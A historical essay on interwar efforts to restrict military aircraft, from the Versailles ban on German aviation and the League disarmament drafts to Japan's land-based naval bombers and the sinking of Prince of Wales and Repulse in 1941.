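The naval treaties left aircraft unlimited, but governments tried to limit them in other ways. The Allies banned German military aviation in 1919 and then spent seven years trying to keep German civil aviation harmless. Lawyers drafted rules for air warfare at The Hague in 1922–23. The League of Nations worked on a general disarmament convention from 1926 to 1934. These attempts provide evidence on whether the Washington aircraft committee was right that nobody could limit the number of military aircraft because civil ones were so easy to convert.

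### The ban on German military aviation

Article 198 of the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in June 1919, barred it from having any military or naval air force. Because the limit was zero, the Allies did not have to agree on a ratio or a unit for measuring air strength, since even one military aircraft was a breach. Germany also had to surrender its existing military aircraft, and it could not build or import any aircraft, even civil ones, for six months from 10 January 1920.

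Allied inspectors enforced these terms. The treaty articles in the US State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control* entitled them to go anywhere in Germany as often as they wished, visit factories and aerodromes, and demand lists of air personnel and equipment. Germany paid 3.1 million gold marks, about $740,000, over more than six years for the air inspectors and the smaller committee that replaced them in 1922.

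The commission had roughly 250 officers from five countries and no troops to back them up. In two years, it put 14,800 aeroplanes and 29,550 engines out of use, according to *Ruthless Methods*, a July 1922 report in New Zealand's Evening Post. Workmen sawed through the fuselages and smashed the cylinders. The inspectors still had to argue about definitions. The treaty covered any "aeroplane shelter", and the Germans claimed that a shed between two aerodrome offices was not one, although it could have held about a dozen aircraft.

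Some owners hid their aircraft. Vocke (1981), in *Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934*, a history of the German civil register, describes approved aircraft parked outside the hangars while newer ones were kept in the buildings next door. Companies hid spare engines behind false walls. When an approved aircraft crashed, some firms cut out the parts with the inspectors' stamps and fitted them to a better aircraft of the same type.

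The Allies extended the ban on building aircraft beyond July 1920. Germany disputed their right to do this and gave in only in May 1921, when the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, its main industrial region. In February 1922 the inspectors listed 190 aircraft that German firms had built or begun since January 1920 in breach of the ban, including about 100 Junkers F 13 airliners. Under a compromise, the Allies would take a quarter of the aircraft, and the owners would get the rest back when the ban ended. But many of the F 13s had already left the country. Some had gone to Danzig, a self-governing city outside Germany, where their owners changed the registration by painting a small "z" after the German "D".

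The inspectors also had to decide which wartime aircraft could fly as civil ones. By the end of March 1921 they had approved 135 civil aircraft, 122 of which had been military. A reconnaissance aircraft from 1918 could carry mail in 1921 after a few changes, which its owner could presumably reverse.

### The rules of 1922

The Allies let Germany build civil aircraft again from 5 May 1922. Three weeks earlier they had sent the German government technical definitions that set limits for civil aircraft, and any aircraft that exceeded one of these limits counted as military. Laurent Eynac, the French air minister, gave most of the figures below in *German Air Traffic*, another Evening Post report of July 1922.

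| Feature | What made an aircraft military |
|---|---|
| Engine power | More than 60 horsepower in a single-seater |
| Speed | More than 170 km/h (106 mph) at 2,000 metres |
| Ceiling | Above 4,000 metres (13,100 feet) |
| Load | More than 600 kg (1,320 pounds) |
| Fuel | More than a prescribed maximum |
| Equipment | Armour, fittings for weapons, or the means to fly without a pilot |
| Airship volume | More than 30,000 cubic metres if rigid, 25,000 if semi-rigid, 20,000 if non-rigid |

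The load limit would have allowed an aircraft to carry one of the 1,100-pound bombs that hit *Ostfriesland* but not one of the 2,000-pound bombs that sank it. The limits worked less well for torpedo aircraft. The Sopwith Cuckoo, which had flown from *Argus*, flew at about 160 km/h with a torpedo of about 450 kg, within both the speed and load limits. The rules on single-seaters' engines and on fittings would have covered it, but a mechanic could remove the fittings. Torpedo aircraft were slow and carried moderate loads, much like small airliners, so performance did not reliably distinguish the two.

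A new Committee of Guarantee checked each design before a manufacturer could build it. Germany had to register its factories, aircraft and pilots, and could keep only as many spare engines as its civil aircraft needed. Eynac thought German industry could soon build between 5,000 and 20,000 commercial aeroplanes. In September 1921, the transport ministry listed 108 licensed aircraft.

#### How the limits dated

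The limits were already too low for the best civil aircraft. In September 1920 the Zeppelin works at Staaken had finished a four-engined, all-metal airliner for 12 to 18 passengers. It could exceed 200 km/h, nearly as fast as the best fighters of that year, and its passengers alone would have weighed more than 600 kg. The Allies had it scrapped in November 1922. They also applied the rules to aircraft long obsolete for combat, including wartime machines that a government office used for aerial photography.

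*German Aircraft*, which the Evening Post took from a British newspaper in July 1922, reported that the rules had made nearly all of Germany's post-war commercial designs useless. The director of the German manufacturers' association argued that the rules also made flying more dangerous. Airlines wanted aircraft to cruise on two-thirds of their power, with a third in reserve for bad weather, but a limit on performance encouraged builders to leave out that reserve. He was defending his industry, but his point about safety was fair.

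As military aircraft improved, the fixed limits restricted airlines more and more without making the Allies much safer. By the mid-1920s ordinary fighters flew at about 250 km/h, so an airliner that could reach 180 km/h was useless as a fighter. Bombers did not need to be as fast as fighters, so the load limit was more useful than the speed limit. But normal airliners in other countries, such as the Fokker F4, also carried more than 600 kg.

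German firms got round the rules by building abroad. Vocke reports that the government paid them to do so, to preserve their expertise. Junkers opened works in Russia and Sweden, Dornier in Switzerland and Italy, and Rohrbach in Denmark, while Heinkel built in Sweden and licensed designs to Japan. Eynac admitted that foreign production was a "delicate point". The inspectors could enter any factory in Germany but had no right to enter factories in Sweden or Switzerland.

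#### Why the Allies lifted them

The Allies replaced these rules in 1926, partly because they needed German airspace. Germany lay across the routes from London and Paris to central and eastern Europe, and from January 1923 it could bar foreign airlines from its aerodromes. In April, the New Zealand Herald's *New Air Services* (1926) reported a Franco-German agreement that would let French aircraft cross Germany. Airlines were planning a service from Paris to Berlin via Cologne. According to the New Zealand Times' *Air Services in Europe* (1926), Germany was still pressing for changes to the rules that separated civil from military aviation, and wanted its former air force officers to be allowed to work in civil aviation. Relations had also improved since the Locarno treaties of 1925, and Germany was about to join the League.

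The two sides settled the matter on 22 May in an exchange of notes, which the League of Nations (1926) published in its treaty series. Germany would still have no air force. It would forbid armoured aircraft and any fittings for guns, bombs or torpedoes. Offenders would face a fine of up to 10,000 marks and three months in prison. Germany would not subsidise amateur flying. Up to 36 soldiers and sailors could learn to fly privately at their own expense, at a rate of six a year, and another 36 who already had licences could continue.

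The notes required a special licence to build or import an aircraft with the characteristics of a "modern" fighter, and the German government could issue one only for races and record attempts. They set no figures for speed, ceiling or load. The standard would rise as fighters improved, so it would not become outdated in the way the 170 km/h limit had, but officials had to judge each case. The licence also covered only fighters. A German company could now build an airliner of any size, provided it had no weapon fittings, although airliners were the civil aircraft most easily turned into bombers.

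The Committee of Guarantee stopped work in August 1926. Germany had to keep registers of aircraft and pilots for the League, but these were not always accurate. ADL, a German association for aviation history, gives the example of a Junkers W 33 that left the register in September 1931, supposedly because of its age. From October it was at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, where the German army secretly trained airmen until 1933. The aircraft returned to Germany in 1934 and received a new registration.

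### The Hague rules

The Washington Conference left the rules of air warfare to a commission of jurists representing the five naval powers and the Netherlands. The commission met at The Hague from December 1922 to February 1923.

*The Acting Secretary of War (Wainwright) to the Secretary of State* forwarded the US War Department's proposals for the meeting, a draft of 47 rules. None limited the number or power of a country's aircraft. The draft forbade bombing to terrorise civilians or destroy private property that had no military use. Near the front, airmen could bomb almost anything except hospitals, churches and similar buildings. More than a hundred miles behind the enemy's lines, they could attack only listed targets, but these included steel mills, railway stations, power plants, warships and dockyards.

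Civil aircraft were much less of a problem for rules of this kind. Under the American draft, a private aircraft in wartime could carry no weapons except a sword and a pistol for each crew member. If it carried bombs, the enemy could treat it as a warplane. The rule depended on what an aircraft was carrying at the time, so nobody had to predict in peacetime which airliners might become bombers.

The jurists agreed on a code that also forbade bombing to terrorise civilians and restricted airmen to military targets. No government ratified it. Ratification would not have addressed Salmond's worry that aircraft were becoming more dangerous to fleets, since warships were legitimate targets under any such code.

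### Numbers and horsepower

The League's Preparatory Commission began work in 1926 on a treaty to limit armies, navies and air forces together. One reason was the Treaty of Versailles. According to the opening of its military section, reproduced in Harvard Law School's *Versailles Treaty, Part V*, Germany was disarming to make possible "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations". Germany argued that the other countries now had to limit their arms too.

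In 1927 the commission favoured the Swedish plan to limit both the number of aircraft and their total horsepower. For example, a limit of 500 aeroplanes alone would let a country replace 500 fighters of 400 horsepower with 500 bombers of 1,000 horsepower, while a limit of 200,000 total horsepower alone would let it build 2,000 machines of 100 horsepower each. Under both limits, a country with 500 aeroplanes could average no more than 400 horsepower per aeroplane, and would have to offset any large bombers with less powerful aircraft or a smaller fleet.

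According to *Question of Limitation*, the delegates thought governments should commit themselves for only five years because aviation was changing quickly. The Washington delegates had agreed to carrier limits lasting almost fifteen years.

#### Measuring an engine

The commission then had to define horsepower. The French proposed a test in which an engine would run for two one-hour periods in dry air at 15°C and normal sea-level pressure. The engine's rating would be the average power it produced.

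That test would have given a consistent figure, but not always a useful one. At 5,000 metres the air is only about 60 per cent as dense as at sea level, so an ordinary engine loses nearly half its power. A supercharger, which pumps compressed air into the engine, can make up much of the loss. A supercharged engine could therefore have the same official rating as an ordinary one but be far more powerful at the height where airmen fought.

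The British and Canadian delegates thought no standard of measurement would be satisfactory. The Americans objected to choosing one in 1930 because engine technology might make it unacceptable by the time the main conference met. The commission left the standard blank and asked the League to consult experts. The experts produced a report in 1931, along with separate proposals from committee members, so they had probably not settled every point.

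### The draft convention of 1930

The commission finished its draft on 9 December 1930. The League of Nations' *Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments* (1932) contains the text and the commission's report on it. Four articles dealt with aircraft:

- Article 25 limited the number and total horsepower of aeroplanes "capable of use in war", both in service and in immediate reserve.
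- Article 26 limited the number, horsepower and volume of airships.
- Article 27 was to explain how to measure horsepower, but the space for the rules was empty.
- Article 28 dealt with civil aviation.

The limits applied to every service that owned aircraft, so it did not matter that Britain's naval aircraft belonged to the Royal Air Force. Governments could also fill in an optional column for the aeroplanes aboard their carriers. The drafters therefore thought a separate limit on carrier aircraft was possible, though no government would have had to accept one. The Washington delegates had not attempted such a limit.

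The commission voted nine to eight to include reserve aircraft, but the limit covered only complete machines. Germany objected that countries could keep as many unassembled aircraft as they liked.

The commission adopted a rule on civil aircraft much like the Washington treaty's rule on merchant ships. Article 28 forbade peacetime preparations for arming civil aircraft. Governments could not require manufacturers to include military features, and they could not subsidise airlines that existed mainly for military purposes. If they lent military aircraft or crews to an airline, these would count towards their limits. Another article required governments to publish the number and total horsepower of their registered civil aircraft every year, which would have shown other countries roughly how many aircraft they might have to face.

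Conversion remained possible because Article 28, as the commission acknowledged, restrained governments but did not oblige them to stop private companies from adapting aircraft for war. The Soviet Union unsuccessfully proposed a complete ban on such adaptation. Canada, which relied on military aircraft and crews for civil work across its huge territory, objected to treating these loans as temporary.

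Britain doubted that limits on numbers and horsepower would be enough. It argued that aeronautics was at such an early stage that aircraft were likely to become much larger, more expensive and more destructive, so it also proposed limiting annual spending on air equipment. Five delegations voted for the proposal, six voted against and thirteen abstained. A spending limit would have made it harder for a country to replace its whole air force with better machines, whatever form the improvement took. But it would have depended on countries reporting their budgets honestly, and prices differed between countries.

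The draft also contained no figures. Its tables listed the countries as A, B, C and D, and the main conference was to decide how many aircraft each could have.

### The British draft of 1933

The conference opened at Geneva in February 1932. That June President Herbert Hoover proposed abolishing all bombers, and in July the conference agreed in principle to limit the number and characteristics of military aircraft. France and several other countries wanted to put civil air transport under international control so that no government could use its airliners as bombers, but the conference never agreed on how to do it.

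On 16 March 1933 the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, presented a complete draft treaty with numerical limits. Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States could each have 500 military aeroplanes, and smaller powers would have fewer. Germany would have none for the time being. No military aeroplane could weigh more than three metric tons empty, apart from troop carriers and flying boats. A permanent commission would work out how countries could eventually abolish military aircraft while supervising civil aviation.

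The British had replaced total horsepower with a maximum weight for each machine, which was easier to check because an inspector could weigh an aeroplane. Like the Washington treaty's rules for carriers, the arrangement limited both the whole force and the size of each unit. It had the same weakness, because designers could still make a three-ton aircraft faster and extend its range.

Equal numbers avoided the argument over ratios that the Washington delegates would have faced. Japan would have been allowed as many aircraft as Britain or the United States, which its naval air director had demanded in 1922, and France would have had to give up its lead. The draft also banned bombing from the air "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions", an exception Britain wanted because the Royal Air Force used bombers to control tribes in places such as Iraq. Other delegations objected to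 it, partly because a country that kept bombers for police work could also use them in a war.

Germany's position caused the biggest dispute. Germany had withdrawn from the talks in 1932 and returned that December only after Britain, France, Italy and the United States accepted in principle its claim to equal rights. Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. France would not reduce its forces without security guarantees and effective inspection, and by October the other powers were proposing a trial period of several years before Germany could have the types of weapons they kept. Germany left the conference on 14 October and announced that it would also leave the League. The remaining delegations kept talking until June 1934 but never agreed on a treaty.

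### Were the obstacles technical or political?

Difficulty in counting aircraft did not cause the conference to collapse. The drafters had found units of measurement that, like tonnage in the Washington treaty, were imperfect but usable. Their rules on civil aviation would have made secret preparations riskier and given other countries some warning. This weakens the 1921 claim that a limit on numbers was impracticable, but does not refute it. No country ever had to keep to these limits, and the drafters had no good way to deal with improvements in quality once the commission had rejected the British spending limit.

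The conference ended because countries disagreed about how many aircraft each could have and whether the others would be safe. They had similar disagreements about armies, even though soldiers were easier to count. The disagreements about aircraft were harder to resolve because airliners could be converted to military use, so France had reason to fear them as well as a future German air force. But a better way of measuring horsepower would not have persuaded France to accept Germany as a military equal.

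The Allies could impose limits on Germany because they did not need its consent. They banned its air force, sent inspectors wherever they liked and threatened to occupy the Ruhr when it resisted. None of the victors would have accepted such treatment from the others. The 1930 draft relied mainly on governments to report their own aircraft, with a permanent commission at Geneva to monitor how they carried out the treaty.

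Germany's limit of zero also made civil aircraft more important than a general limit would have. A hundred converted airliners would have been a modest addition to a British force limited to 500 military aeroplanes, but they would have been Germany's entire air force. This is why the Allies needed detailed definitions of a civil aircraft, and why those definitions did so much damage to German airlines.

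For more than a decade, the ban kept Germany from having an air force that could fight a war, but it was less successful at keeping Germany from preparing to build one. German engineers kept designing aircraft, at home and abroad, and the army trained some of its airmen at Lipetsk. Germany revealed its new air force in March 1935. Many of its first bombers were versions of the Junkers Ju 52, an airliner that was too large for the 1922 rules but not for the 1926 rules.

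## Faster aircraft and land-based naval bombers, 1922 to 1941

The Martin bombers that sank *Ostfriesland* in 1921 flew at just under 100 miles an hour. Twenty years later, Japanese naval bombers sank two British capital ships about 400 miles from their own airfields, too far for a Martin to have flown and returned. No naval treaty had ever applied to such aircraft, and because they flew from land, they used none of Japan's carrier tonnage.

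### How quickly aircraft improved

The figures in this table are approximate. Air forces tested their aircraft in different conditions, and any aircraft's range fell as its load rose.

| Aircraft | Entered service | Top speed | Range | Bombs or torpedo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Land-based bombers** | | | | |
| Martin MB-2 (US) | 1920 | 99 mph | 400–560 miles | 2,000 lb |
| Keystone B-3A (US) | 1930 | 114 mph | 860 miles | 2,500 lb |
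| Mitsubishi G3M (Japan) | 1936 | 230 mph | 2,125 miles | 1,100 lb |
| Mitsubishi G4M (Japan) | 1941 | 265 mph | 3,075 miles | 2,200 lb |
| **Carrier torpedo aircraft** | | | | |
| Sopwith Cuckoo (Britain) | 1918 | 100 mph | 330 miles | 1,000 lb |
| Martin T4M (US) | 1928 | 114 mph | 360 miles | 1,600 lb |
| Fairey Swordfish (Britain) | 1936 | 140 mph | 520 miles | 1,600 lb |
| Douglas TBD (US) | 1937 | 206 mph | 435 miles | 1,900 lb |
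| Nakajima B5N2 (Japan) | 1940 | 235 mph | 600 miles | 1,800 lb |

The ranges and loads of the two Mitsubishi bombers come from the Admiralty's *Battle Summary No. 14 (Revised)* (1955), a British staff history. It lists their top speeds as 270 and 283 mph, but later reference works usually give the lower figures shown here.

Bombers gained little speed in the 1920s. In 1930 the US Army was still buying Keystone biplanes only 15 mph faster than the Martin. A Japanese army bomber of the early 1930s, the Type 93, reached 155 mph, according to Wonders of World Aviation's *Japanese Air Force*. The G3M, which followed within a few years, was twice as fast as the Keystone and flew more than twice as far. Carrier aircraft improved at about the same time. The T4M of 1928 carried a much heavier torpedo than the Cuckoo but was hardly faster. The later TBD and B5N2 were twice as fast as the Cuckoo.

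Slow aircraft could still be effective, however. A few Swordfish biplanes put three Italian battleships out of action at Taranto in November 1940, and another jammed the rudder of the German battleship *Bismarck* the following May.

In 1921 Captain Johnson thought battleships were safe in mid-ocean because no carrier aircraft could lift the big bombs. Carrier aircraft still couldn't lift them for most of the 1920s. On 21 March 1930, the Martin XT5M-1 passed its diving tests. It was the first dive bomber designed to deliver a 1,000-pound bomb, according to a chronology from the Naval History and Heritage Command. The naval powers signed the London treaty a month later and again left aircraft unlimited.

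Aircraft became obsolete much faster than the treaty allowed carriers to be replaced. Under its 20-year rule, *Saratoga*, completed in 1927, would have had to serve until 1947. It flew T4Ms in 1929 and received the first TBDs in 1937. By June 1942 the TBD was obsolete too. At the Battle of Midway that month, three American carriers launched 41 TBDs, lost all but a few and scored no hits.

### What made them faster

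Drag, the resistance of the air, grows with the square of speed, and the power needed to overcome it grows with the cube. An aircraft shaped like the Martin would need more than twelve times the power to fly at the G3M's 230 mph instead of 99 mph at the same altitude. The G3M reached its top speed at nearly 14,000 feet, where the air is about a third thinner than at sea level, which reduces the power needed to about eight times the Martin's. The G3M's two engines produced only about two and a half times as much power as the Martin's. A better shape and better propellers accounted for the remaining factor of about three.

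Most of the improvement in shape came from metal construction. The Martin had two pairs of fabric-covered wings, and the struts and wires that held them together caused a lot of drag. A metal wing could be strong enough without outside bracing, so one pair was sufficient. Designers also made the wheels fold away after take-off. The folding mechanism was hardly worth the extra weight at 100 mph, but at 200 mph it saved considerable power.

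Superchargers let engines keep their power in the thin air at high altitude. Fixed-pitch propellers had to compromise between takeoff and fast flight, but variable-pitch propellers let pilots change the angle of the blades. At a shallow angle, the engine could turn quickly and pull a heavy aircraft off the ground, while a steeper angle suited fast flight.

The same changes increased range. The standard formula, named after the French aircraft builder Louis Breguet, is

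range = (η ÷ c) × (L ÷ D) × ln(W₁ ÷ W₂)

Here η is the propeller's efficiency, c is the fuel the engine burns per unit of work, L ÷ D is the ratio of lift to drag, and W₁ and W₂ are the aircraft's weights before and after it burns its fuel. A clean monoplane could have nearly twice the lift-to-drag ratio of a biplane, and so nearly twice the range on the same share of fuel. Carrying more fuel also helped, since raising it from 25 to 40 per cent of take-off weight increases range by more than three-quarters.

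Much of this technology was civil as well as military. The Boeing 247 and Douglas DC-2, American airliners of 1933 and 1934, already combined metal wings, supercharged engines and retractable wheels. A treaty that limited only military aircraft would not have stopped engineers from learning how to build better bombers.

### Why Japan's navy flew bombers from land

The Washington treaty gave Japan three-fifths of the American tonnage in battleships and carriers. Japanese admirals expected the American fleet to cross the Pacific if war came, and planned to weaken it on the way so that their own battleships would have a fair chance. The Marshalls, the Carolines and all the Marianas except Guam lay along the route, and Japan had governed them since the First World War under a League of Nations mandate.

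The navy could send bombers from these islands to attack the American carriers, along with aircraft from its own carriers. Tsukamoto, in *Naval Air Operation*, puts the bombers' combat radius at 650 miles. This is much less than half the ranges in the table, because a bomber needed fuel to search for ships and fight, and could not fly its longest distance with a full load. According to Tsukamoto, the Americans relied on carriers because they had few islands to fly from, while the Japanese could accept smaller air groups on their carriers because they would have bombers ashore.

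The London conference of 1930 gave Japan's navy another reason to expand in the air. Far Outliers' *Effects of Arms Control on Japan, 1930* (2016) reprints part of the memoir of Tameichi Hara, a destroyer captain. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers but got 62 per cent, by Hara's figures. The navy was also disappointed to get only equality in submarines, because Japan already had 77,900 tons to America's 52,700. Hara recalls that officers were furious and began to treat the United States as the probable enemy. He later thought the quarrel silly, because American shipyards far outbuilt Japan's during the war.

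On 6 April 1930 a press cable from Tokyo reported that Japanese naval experts, disappointed by the talks, were demanding ten more "aviation corps" and wanted to fund them with most of the money saved by not building battleships, according to the Manawatu Standard's *Naval Conference* (1930). The new treaty counted small carriers for the first time, which removed the other obvious way to put more aircraft over the sea, but it still did not limit land-based aircraft.

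Two years later the Japanese navy asked for £46 million over three years for new ships and aircraft. The Auckland Star's *Japanese Navy* (1932) reports that £10 million of this, more than a fifth, was for aerodromes. *Replenish Navy*, a cable with a subheading about the "menace of aircraft vessels", reports that the government adopted a £44 million version in June 1933 in response to American building. Roosevelt had just funded *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*. The United States was therefore building carriers up to its treaty limit while Japan was paying for airfields, which the treaties did not limit.

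In 1937 Japan began to expand its naval air force to about 50 squadrons and 1,300 aircraft within five or six years, instead of the 11 squadrons originally planned. These figures come from an American naval intelligence file that Warships Research's *Japanese naval air force under the Third Replenishment Plan in 1937* (2024) summarises. At the end of that year, Japan's five carriers could hold perhaps 260 aircraft in total.

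The London settlement probably enlarged and hastened a land-based naval air policy that Japan had already begun. Japan had started to form 17 shore-based air units in 1926, four years before the London conference, and its islands would have been useful for bombers under any treaty. But the demands of April 1930 show that naval officers regarded aircraft as compensation for the ships they could not have. David Evans and Mark Peattie's history of the Japanese navy, *Kaigun* (1997), also connects the growth of the navy's land-based air force with the treaty limits.

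#### Yamamoto's bomber

Rear Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who had been a naval adviser at the London conference, was in charge of technical development for naval aircraft by 1933. He wanted an all-metal bomber that could fly from the Pacific islands and attack a fleet approaching Japan, according to History of War's *Mitsubishi G3M Type 96 Attack Bomber 'Nell'*. The navy's first attempt at a modern long-range bomber, the Hiro G2H, had flown early that year. It had the range but was too slow, and the navy got only eight, as History of War's *Mitsubishi G1M1* records.

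Mitsubishi received a contract in the spring of 1933 and had the G3M flying by July 1935. In August 1937 the navy used it to bomb Chinese cities from Formosa, now Taiwan, and from southern Japan. That year the navy also asked for a successor, the G4M. It carried 1,000 kilograms of bombs or a torpedo inside its body, where they caused no drag, while the G3M carried its load outside. Pacific Eagles' *Mitsubishi G4M Type 1 “Betty”* notes that the G4M had no self-sealing fuel tanks. The navy had chosen speed and range over protection, which left the aircraft very vulnerable to fighters.

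### 10 December 1941

Britain sent the battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse* to Singapore in 1941, hoping to deter Japan from war. *Prince of Wales* was almost new, and its designers had worked within the treaty limit of 35,000 tons. A carrier was supposed to go with them, but *Indomitable* had run aground and no other was available.

Japanese troops began landing in northern Malaya and Siam on 8 December. That evening Admiral Tom Phillips left Singapore with the two big ships and four destroyers to attack the transports. He had asked for fighters but learned during the night that he would not get any, because the army was losing the northern airfields. He decided to go on unless Japanese aircraft spotted him. On the evening of the 9th they did, and he turned back. Around midnight he received a false report of a landing at Kuantan, which was on his way home, and went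 to investigate.

Kuantan was 400 miles from the Japanese airfields in French Indochina, and the British expected to be fairly safe at that distance. According to the Admiralty's history, no air force in the war had yet made a long-range torpedo attack, and dive bombers had stayed within 200 miles of their airfields. British officers also had a low opinion of Japanese airmen and little reliable information about their aircraft.

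The Japanese navy had 99 bombers near Saigon. On the morning of the 10th it sent out 84 aircraft, 50 with torpedoes and 34 with bombs. They were G3Ms and G4Ms, which the navy called the Type 96 and Type 1. They flew south almost as far as Singapore without seeing the ships, and found them on the way back.

| Time | Attack | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| 11:13–11:22 | 8 bombers on *Repulse* | 1 bomb |
| 11:41–11:44 | 9 torpedo aircraft, mainly on *Prince of Wales* | 1 or 2 torpedoes |
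| 11:56–11:59 | 9 torpedo aircraft and a group of bombers on *Repulse* | None |
| 12:19–12:27 | Several groups of torpedo aircraft on both ships | 4 torpedoes on *Prince of Wales*, 5 on *Repulse* |
| 12:44 | Bombers on *Prince of Wales* | 1 bomb |

The first torpedo attack flooded an engine room on *Prince of Wales*, damaged its steering, cut its speed to 15 knots and knocked out nearly all its 5.25-inch anti-aircraft guns. The crew never fully regained control. Captain William Tennant of *Repulse* turned his ship to run parallel with the torpedoes. In his report in The Gazette, he estimated that he avoided perhaps a dozen in one attack. The Naval Historical Society of Australia says the ship avoided 19 in the first wave. He could not avoid torpedoes coming from several directions at once. *Repulse* sank at 12:33 and *Prince of Wales* at 13:20.

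At least one torpedo in five hit its target. The two bomb hits did little serious damage because neither went through the armoured deck. The damage that mattered was below the waterline, as it had been on *Ostfriesland*.

The Admiralty's figures for the crews and survivors put the deaths on *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse* at 840. The Japanese lost three aircraft in the attack and a fourth in a crash landing, and two scouts never returned. Another 28 aircraft came back damaged, and 18 airmen were killed, according to doc.surf's *Sinking of Prince of Wales and Repulse*.

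The battle settled part of the old argument between General Mitchell and the Joint Board, because land-based aircraft sank two ships that, unlike the targets of 1921, were steaming at up to 25 knots and shooting back. But the ships had no fighter protection. Phillips did not ask for fighters during the attack. Tennant's report that aircraft were bombing his ship reached air headquarters only at 12:19, and the fighters arrived as *Prince of Wales* was capsizing.

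A battle off Rabaul on 20 February 1942 suggests how much fighters mattered. Seventeen G4Ms attacked the American carrier *Lexington* with bombs. Its fighters were in the air, and the Japanese lost fifteen aircraft without hitting the ship. They had no torpedoes that day, so the comparison is not exact. But the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) similarly concluded from the war as a whole that ships could operate within range of enemy airfields if their own side controlled the air.

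### Did Article XIX restrict airfields?

Long-range bombers needed somewhere to land, so limits on island bases could have restrained them indirectly. Foreign Relations of the United States' *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922) gives the full text of Article XIX, which set such limits. It froze fortifications and naval bases on most American and some British islands in the Pacific, in Hong Kong, and on Formosa and several other Japanese islands. In these places, the United States, Britain and Japan could not build new bases, strengthen coastal defences or add to facilities for repairing and maintaining naval forces. Hawaii was exempt, and so was Singapore, which lay west of the area it covered. The article does not mention aircraft or airfields.

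The delegates were thinking about battleships when they agreed to freeze island bases. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a record of a 1936 American government meeting, quotes the minutes of the 1921 talks. Katō believed Japan deserved battleship tonnage equal to 70 per cent of America's and asked how he could justify 60 per cent at home. He suggested that a freeze on American island bases would help. A fleet needed docks and fuel close to where it fought, so the freeze would make it harder for American battleships to operate near Japan.

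Britain tested the article in Hong Kong. When the colony asked for an air base in the mid-1920s, the Committee of Imperial Defence in London refused because of the treaty, according to a history from the Hong Kong Marine Department. The governor then argued that the aerodrome would be mainly for commerce and the police, though the Royal Air Force could use it too. His despatch, in the Hong Kong Government records, also passed on a report that the Japanese army planned to station an air wing in Formosa and that American government lawyers had decided this would not break the treaty. The governor had the report from a British attaché, who had heard it from an American one.

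Britain went ahead with the aerodrome in February 1927, when it feared an attack on Hong Kong from China. The Foreign Office (1927) told its ambassadors in Tokyo and Washington to explain that the aerodrome did not infringe the treaty. If the Japanese seemed likely to object, the ambassador could mention their own air base on Formosa. Grew (1927), at the State Department, replied on 14 March only that "due note has been taken", neither agreeing nor protesting. In practice, governments could build airfields in the restricted area, especially if they called them civil. The difficulty of separating civil from military flying, which had kept aircraft out of the treaty, also made it hard to apply the treaty to airfields.

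The United States gained a civil air route across the Pacific. The navy closed its seaplane station on Guam in 1931, according to the Pan Am Historical Foundation. *Navy Grants Air Company Right To Build Ports* (1935) reports that in March 1935 the navy gave Pan American Airways permission to build on Guam, Wake and Midway. On Guam the airline moved into an abandoned Marine Corps base that the navy had offered, according to the National Park Service. A May 1935 newspaper article, *Islands and the Air Age*, remarked that the navy's air arm was apparently "following their trail".

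Article XIX seems to have held back American air bases on Guam more than elsewhere. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Guam Our Western Outpost* said in 1940 that the treaty had most directly affected Guam, a potential air base only 1,300 miles from Japan's main island. But the article lapsed with the rest of the treaty at the end of 1936, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1937), and the United States still did not build a base there. In 1939 Congress refused money for work on Guam's harbour. Gilbert, in *Guam on the Front Line*, records that naval air stations on Midway and Wake were nearly finished by late 1941, while Guam had none because it was too close to Japan. By 1936 the United States had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them, as the navy's senior officer pointed out at that year's meeting, although no treaty had prevented fortification for most of that time.

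The League's mandate separately prohibited military and naval bases on Japan's mandated islands. Japan laid out airfields there in the 1930s that it described as civil. The airfields used on 10 December 1941 were in French Indochina, which Japanese troops had begun to occupy in 1940. Neither set of rules covered them, and the treaty's freeze on bases on the signatories' own islands could not prevent a signatory from occupying another country's territory.

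### Carriers in the open Pacific

The limit on carriers still mattered despite land-based bombers. The Marshall Islands are more than 2,000 miles from Pearl Harbor, so even a G4M could not have bombed the American fleet there and flown home. Japan instead attacked on 7 December with about 350 aircraft from six carriers. It had ten carriers in all, by the Admiralty's count, while the Allies had three in the Pacific.

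Carriers also decided the largest naval battles of 1942. At Midway in June, dive bombers from three American carriers sank four Japanese carriers. American bombers and torpedo aircraft based on the island attacked the same ships without hitting any. The battle shows that carriers were valuable enough to be worth limiting, but it does not prove that land-based aircraft were ineffective, because many of their crews were inexperienced.

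The treaty limits lapsed at the end of 1936 but still affected the fleets that fought at Midway more than five years later. The two navies had begun all seven carriers there except *Hornet* while the limits were in force. But every type of aircraft that flew from them had entered service after the limits lapsed. Carriers took years to build and lasted for decades, so navies had to fight with ships from the treaty years even though they had replaced all the aircraft.

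On 10 December, by contrast, the Japanese sent out more aircraft from airfields than *Sōryū* could carry. Putting as many on carriers would have taken at least 16,000 tons of Japan's 81,000-ton carrier allowance under the treaty. The treaty therefore limited the ships Japan needed to attack Hawaii, but not the aircraft it used to defend its own waters or to attack from captured airfields.

### Would a limit on aircraft have made a difference?

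A limit that ended in 1936 would have done little to stop the bombers that sank *Prince of Wales*. The G3M was just entering service then, and the navy had not yet asked for the G4M. Under a limit on numbers, Mitsubishi could still have built a few prototypes and then gone into full production in 1937. A country could expand its air force quickly. Germany's was still small in March 1935 but had thousands of modern aircraft by September 1939.

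A limit on aircraft size might have had more effect, at least while it lasted. Under the three-ton limit in Britain's 1933 draft treaty, Japan could not have kept the G3M as a bomber, since it weighed about five tons empty. But the draft exempted troop carriers, and the G3M also served as a transport. The carrier aircraft that attacked Pearl Harbor all weighed less than three tons, so the rule would have restricted the land-based bombers that the naval treaties did not cover, but not the best carrier aircraft. To limit those as well, the powers would have needed the draft's cap of 500 aircraft for each country, which Japan would have had to divide between its army and navy.

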